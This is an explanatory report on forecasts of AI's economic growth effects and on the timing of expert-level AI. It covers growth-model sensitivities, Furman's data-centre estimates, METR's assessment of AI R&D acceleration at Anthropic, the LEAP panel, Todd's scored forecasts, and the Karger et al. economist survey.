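Feedback in research has the largest effect, moving the result from under 1% to growth without limit. Robots come second and elasticity third. Economists disagree most openly about elasticity, and the ceiling disappears once it crosses 1. The starting share changes the result by a factor of about two. The speed of the transition doesn't change the final level, but it has a large effect on the annual growth figures that make headlines. A doubling is 7% a year over ten years and less than 2% over forty.

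The order of the rows can change with the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, output would grow to over 260 times today's level if cognitive work increased 1,000-fold, compared with 4 times if it increased 10-fold, so the last row would become one of the most important.

The last two rows bear on the comparison with top experts. If elasticity is low, replacing competent AI with brilliant AI adds almost nothing to the output of tasks that AI already does in abundance. Brilliant AI helps growth only if clients trust it with work they would not otherwise give to AI, which raises the share, or if it sustains the research loop. A growth forecast that assumes top-expert AI may therefore depend on that assumption mainly for research and hardly at all for office work.

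### What had happened by late 2026

AI's clearest effect on the American economy so far has come from the boom in building data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to simulate the United States without that boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November 2026), Furman concluded that construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to GDP. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the effect was about 0.6%. The economy was already close to full employment, so some of the extra demand raised interest rates instead of output, which held back other investment such as housing.

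A year earlier, Furman had calculated that without data centres and information technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That calculation only subtracted one kind of spending from the total. The later one is the better guide to AI's effect because it also accounts for imports and for what the rest of the economy would have done without the boom.

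Neither figure includes higher output from the same workers, which is the effect the growth models are about. Furman sees signs of it but calls them "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that in July Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to growth in total since 2019. By his account, perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well and gained a lot. Most had barely started, and some had become less productive while their staff worked out how to use it.

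Federal Reserve economists are similarly cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites growth of 0.07% in a measure that also counts capital and removes the effect of working people and equipment harder.

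Official statistics may miss part of the gain. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that they understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. It also reports that one in five American workers now uses AI for tasks they used to give to another person.

These small effects rule out GATE's standard path, which required trillions more in investment by now, but they do little to distinguish between the other models. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

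## What forecasters expect, and how much growth they attach to it

The growth models assume expert-level AI, so forecasting actual growth also requires a date for its arrival. Published dates range from early 2027 to the second half of the century. The forecasters don't restrict how the AI is trained, so their dates apply to the looser readings of "trained on text". A system that met the strict reading could not arrive earlier than the first system that met the looser ones.

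### Nobel-level AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company gave no probability and no way to check the prediction.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to give Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI a probability and a test. He assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%. He would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously had none of the abilities he had listed for powerful AI, such as taking over AI research. To allow an earlier check, he compressed the schedule of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027.

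| Month | What Greenblatt would expect inside an AI company if Anthropic were right |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
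| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend continued, AI would complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, far short of tasks that take months. He thought only a breakthrough could close the gap, and that breakthroughs of that size happen about once a decade.

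AI progressed faster than the trend, reaching the December level in May. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported on 8 May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The speed-up in engineers' work is harder to establish. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an April survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 4 times, which would have been ahead of Greenblatt's schedule, but Daniel Kokotajlo's own August estimate of 2 times would have been behind it. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

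By December 2026 AI had met Anthropic's standard in mathematics but not in most disciplines. The best public model still failed most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI thought that AI could not yet automate AI research. On public evidence, AI appears to have missed Greenblatt's December milestone, although companies have not released some of their strongest models. His final test is still seven months away. He points out that even a well-judged 50% forecast fails half the time, so a miss would be only weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement.

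### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

The case for early dates became stronger in November 2026, when METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI's help with the research explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

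Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation, before any allowance for error in the 80%. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. (Research also needs computing power, so progress normally speeds up by less than the researchers do.)

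The result surprised them. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All the authors now expect that in 2027. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which fits the October 2027 projection from test scores.

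Forecasts like these are sensitive to how much AI is helping now. The group's simplest model, from August, predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. If u is the present speed-up in coding, the model assumes that u − 1 keeps doubling every d months and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The wait in months is then

d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

With Kokotajlo's values, a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, the wait is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The wait is 13 months with the speed-up of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and 33 months with METR's 1.2, so the choice of survey moves the date by 20 months.

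In November Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI will replace human researchers, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share inputs, chiefly METR's estimate and Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

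The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, though its authors call for an industry-wide pause. The overall chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 must therefore be lower than their figure, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is.

### The experts who expect 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, defined as a system that meets the institute's 90th-percentile standard at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters,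 people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

Because those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, the overall chances are lower. Multiplying the medians gives roughly

0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

and 40% by 2050. Lifland and colleagues therefore think that AI is more likely to meet a harder standard by the end of 2027 than the panel thinks it is to meet an easier one by 2039.

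Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's report. But the experts' views had changed little in the nine months before that. Those who answered both times raised their expectation of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Progress was already close to overtaking their short-term forecasts. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out three days before the survey closed.

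### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He later checked his own and other people's forecasts against events and found that nearly all had predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
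| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most on both tests. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Anthropic's forecast of early 2027, made about two years ahead, would shift to between early 2027 and early 2031.

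One of Todd's mistakes was not fully appreciating that steady progress can double a test score from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. It was also unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the slower one before it.

This record is a good reason to distrust the panel's later dates, but it doesn't support any particular earlier date. Eighteen months is a short time, Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them concern test scores, which have risen faster than AI's ability to do whole jobs. The economic forecasts held up best. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

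### Three versions of 2030

Someone may forecast low growth because they expect weak AI, or because they expect strong AI to have little effect. To separate these reasons, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to predict growth under three assumptions about AI in 2030 (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each participant about eight hours. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from a group of especially well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

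In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. It writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person up to five days, and it can help laboratories make rapid but incremental advances. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

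In the rapid scenario, AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. It reduces years of research to months or days, writes prize-winning novels, and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can work in any home in the world, fix the plumbing, and do the factory jobs that require the most dexterity.

All three scenarios describe what AI can do as reliably and cheaply as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The rapid scenario is closest to TED-AI, and every group thought it was the least likely. The growth figures below are median forecasts of the average annual rate from 2045 to 2049. The last column gives an 80% interval, from the median forecaster's 10th percentile to their 90th.

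| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | Growth, all things considered | Growth in rapid scenario | 80% interval in rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Economists gave the moderate scenario 47.4% and the slow one 38.6%, so most of them expected considerable progress. They just did not expect it to change growth much. Their medians for 2050 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.8% in the moderate one. Weighting all three by their probabilities gives

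0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

which is close to the 2.5% they gave directly. Even an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would add only about one percentage point.

### What one point does by 2050

One extra percentage point of growth a year makes a large difference over 25 years. An economy that grows at 2.5% doubles in 28 years, and one that grows at 3.5% doubles in 20. Karger and colleagues calculate that American GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in economists' overall forecast. The table shows the effect of other growth rates, each held constant.

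| Annual growth for 25 years | GDP at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times |
| 2.5% | 1.9 times |
| 3.5% | 2.4 times |
| 5.3% | 3.6 times |
| 7% | 5.4 times |
| 30% | about 700 times |

The economists' 80% interval ranges from almost no growth to an economy more than five times its present size. Growth near the middle of that range has happened before. The American economy grew by an average of about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

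In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. With fewer people working, output per hour would have to grow faster than the GDP forecast suggests, and the economists' median forecast for that growth was 4% a year.

### Where the disagreement lies

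In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability curve to each economist's forecasts and pooling the curves. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios, then divided the total variance of the forecasts into four parts. These are the results for growth up to 2030.

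| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from the typical economist being very unsure, rather than from economists disagreeing with each other. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from different views about the economy, and the results for 2050 are almost the same. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong about the main source of disagreement.

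The 0.3% doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The method measures how much that disagreement matters for growth, as

(difference in expected growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the economists' probabilities)

Suppose economists expect rapid AI to add 1 point of growth, and the probabilities they assign to it have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, which roughly fits the published results. Their disagreement about its likelihood then contributes 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064 to the variance, about 0.3% of the total of 2.23. If they had expected rapid AI to add 20 points, the same disagreement would contribute 2.56, more than the entire current variance.

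An example in the paper's appendix shows the same effect. Two imaginary forecasters expect growth of close to 2% unless AI progress is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Disagreement about the pace of AI then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for only 3%. So Karger and colleagues' result holds for economists who think even superhuman AI would add about a percentage point to growth. Cunningham could still be right about a wider group that includes people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge their sample may miss the most extreme views.

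*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, does find a large disagreement about capabilities. Among the company's staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. That supports Cunningham, at least on jobs. But Anthropic's staff have more experience of AI than most people and a financial interest in its success.

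### Robots in the rapid scenario

Karger and colleagues' results cannot show how much growth economists would expect from a system with top-expert abilities but no body, because the rapid scenario also includes excellent robots. In the example with two inputs, cognitive and physical work, robots made one of the largest differences to output, so someone who took the scenario literally should expect less growth without them.

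Some forecasters did not take the description literally. In their written explanations, they mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than it described. Their forecasts may be closer to the disembodied case, but nobody asked them for separate figures. These differences also make the variance results harder to interpret, since people with different assumptions about robotics will appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because most departures from the description went in the same direction.

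The economists' median forecasts put GDP in 2050 about 40% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In the growth models, Jones and Tonetti's preferred values limit the gain from unlimited cognitive work alone to less than 20%, and an elasticity of 0.5 limits it to about 50%. So the economists expect superhuman AI with robots to add about as much as these models allow for AI without robots.

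### Vote shares and probabilities

LEAP used the same three scenarios first. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots by 2030, when forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect comparable robots until 2032. It also argued that the lack of an option for stagnation might push people towards higher forecasts.

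The second was that the institute had misreported the answers. It had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, then presented the average answers as the chance of each scenario. Those are different quantities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. In December 2025 the institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

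A co-author defended the report's scenarios, saying that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Adding more scenarios would also have made a long survey longer.

Karger and colleagues avoided the second problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the experts' most common choice. But they kept the scenarios, so the first problem remains. They also showed respondents the earlier panel's average answers, including 22.3% for the rapid scenario. This may have influenced respondents, although the economists' own average for that scenario was well below 22.3%.

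Events have since weakened the first objection for cognitive work. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but by mid-2026 it had already gone beyond that in mathematics. The critic may still be right about household robots. An error in the probabilities would barely affect the economists' growth forecast. Raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two in proportion, would add only about 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2050.

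### Why the survey's range is so narrow

Growth models allow anything from almost no effect to unlimited growth, including the 30% a year that some economists discuss. No group in the survey had a median forecast above 5.3% a year, even for the rapid scenario. But a quarter of the AI experts gave 10% or more as their central forecast for that scenario in 2050.

The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so after they became available. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that ageing populations, trade wars and political instability could offset part of the gain. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever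 sustained double-digit growth. Some also thought that rapid AI progress could reduce GDP through war, social collapse or large numbers of people leaving work.

Delay explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By 2050, firms would have had twenty years to adopt AI that already matched the best people in 2030, and AI could help them do it. A shortage of robot factories is also a less convincing explanation if robots can do the most skilled factory work. The economists' caution about 2050 depends more on the argument that growth has stayed within a narrow range through every earlier technology.

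People who expect much faster growth reply that no earlier technology could replace workers in general, including the researchers who invent the next technology. The survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly cited scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh the obstacles. But few argue that explosive growth is certain. As Karger and colleagues note, Erdil and Besiroglu gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if AI is developed that can broadly replace human labour.

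The survey's design may also have kept the forecasts close together. Respondents saw a graph of past growth next to the question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some relied on it too heavily. Anthropic's survey instead asked people about AI and their own work, and the researchers used an economic model to calculate the growth that the answers implied. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median implied growth for 2030 was 5.4% for 10,980 American adults and 17.1% for 1,334 Anthropic employees, with beliefs about how much time AI saves contributing most to the difference.

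When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.4% a year up to 2030, and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. The two surveys used different people and slightly different measures, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anthropic's model may leave out obstacles that people have in mind, or people who predict GDP directly may start from past growth and adjust too little.
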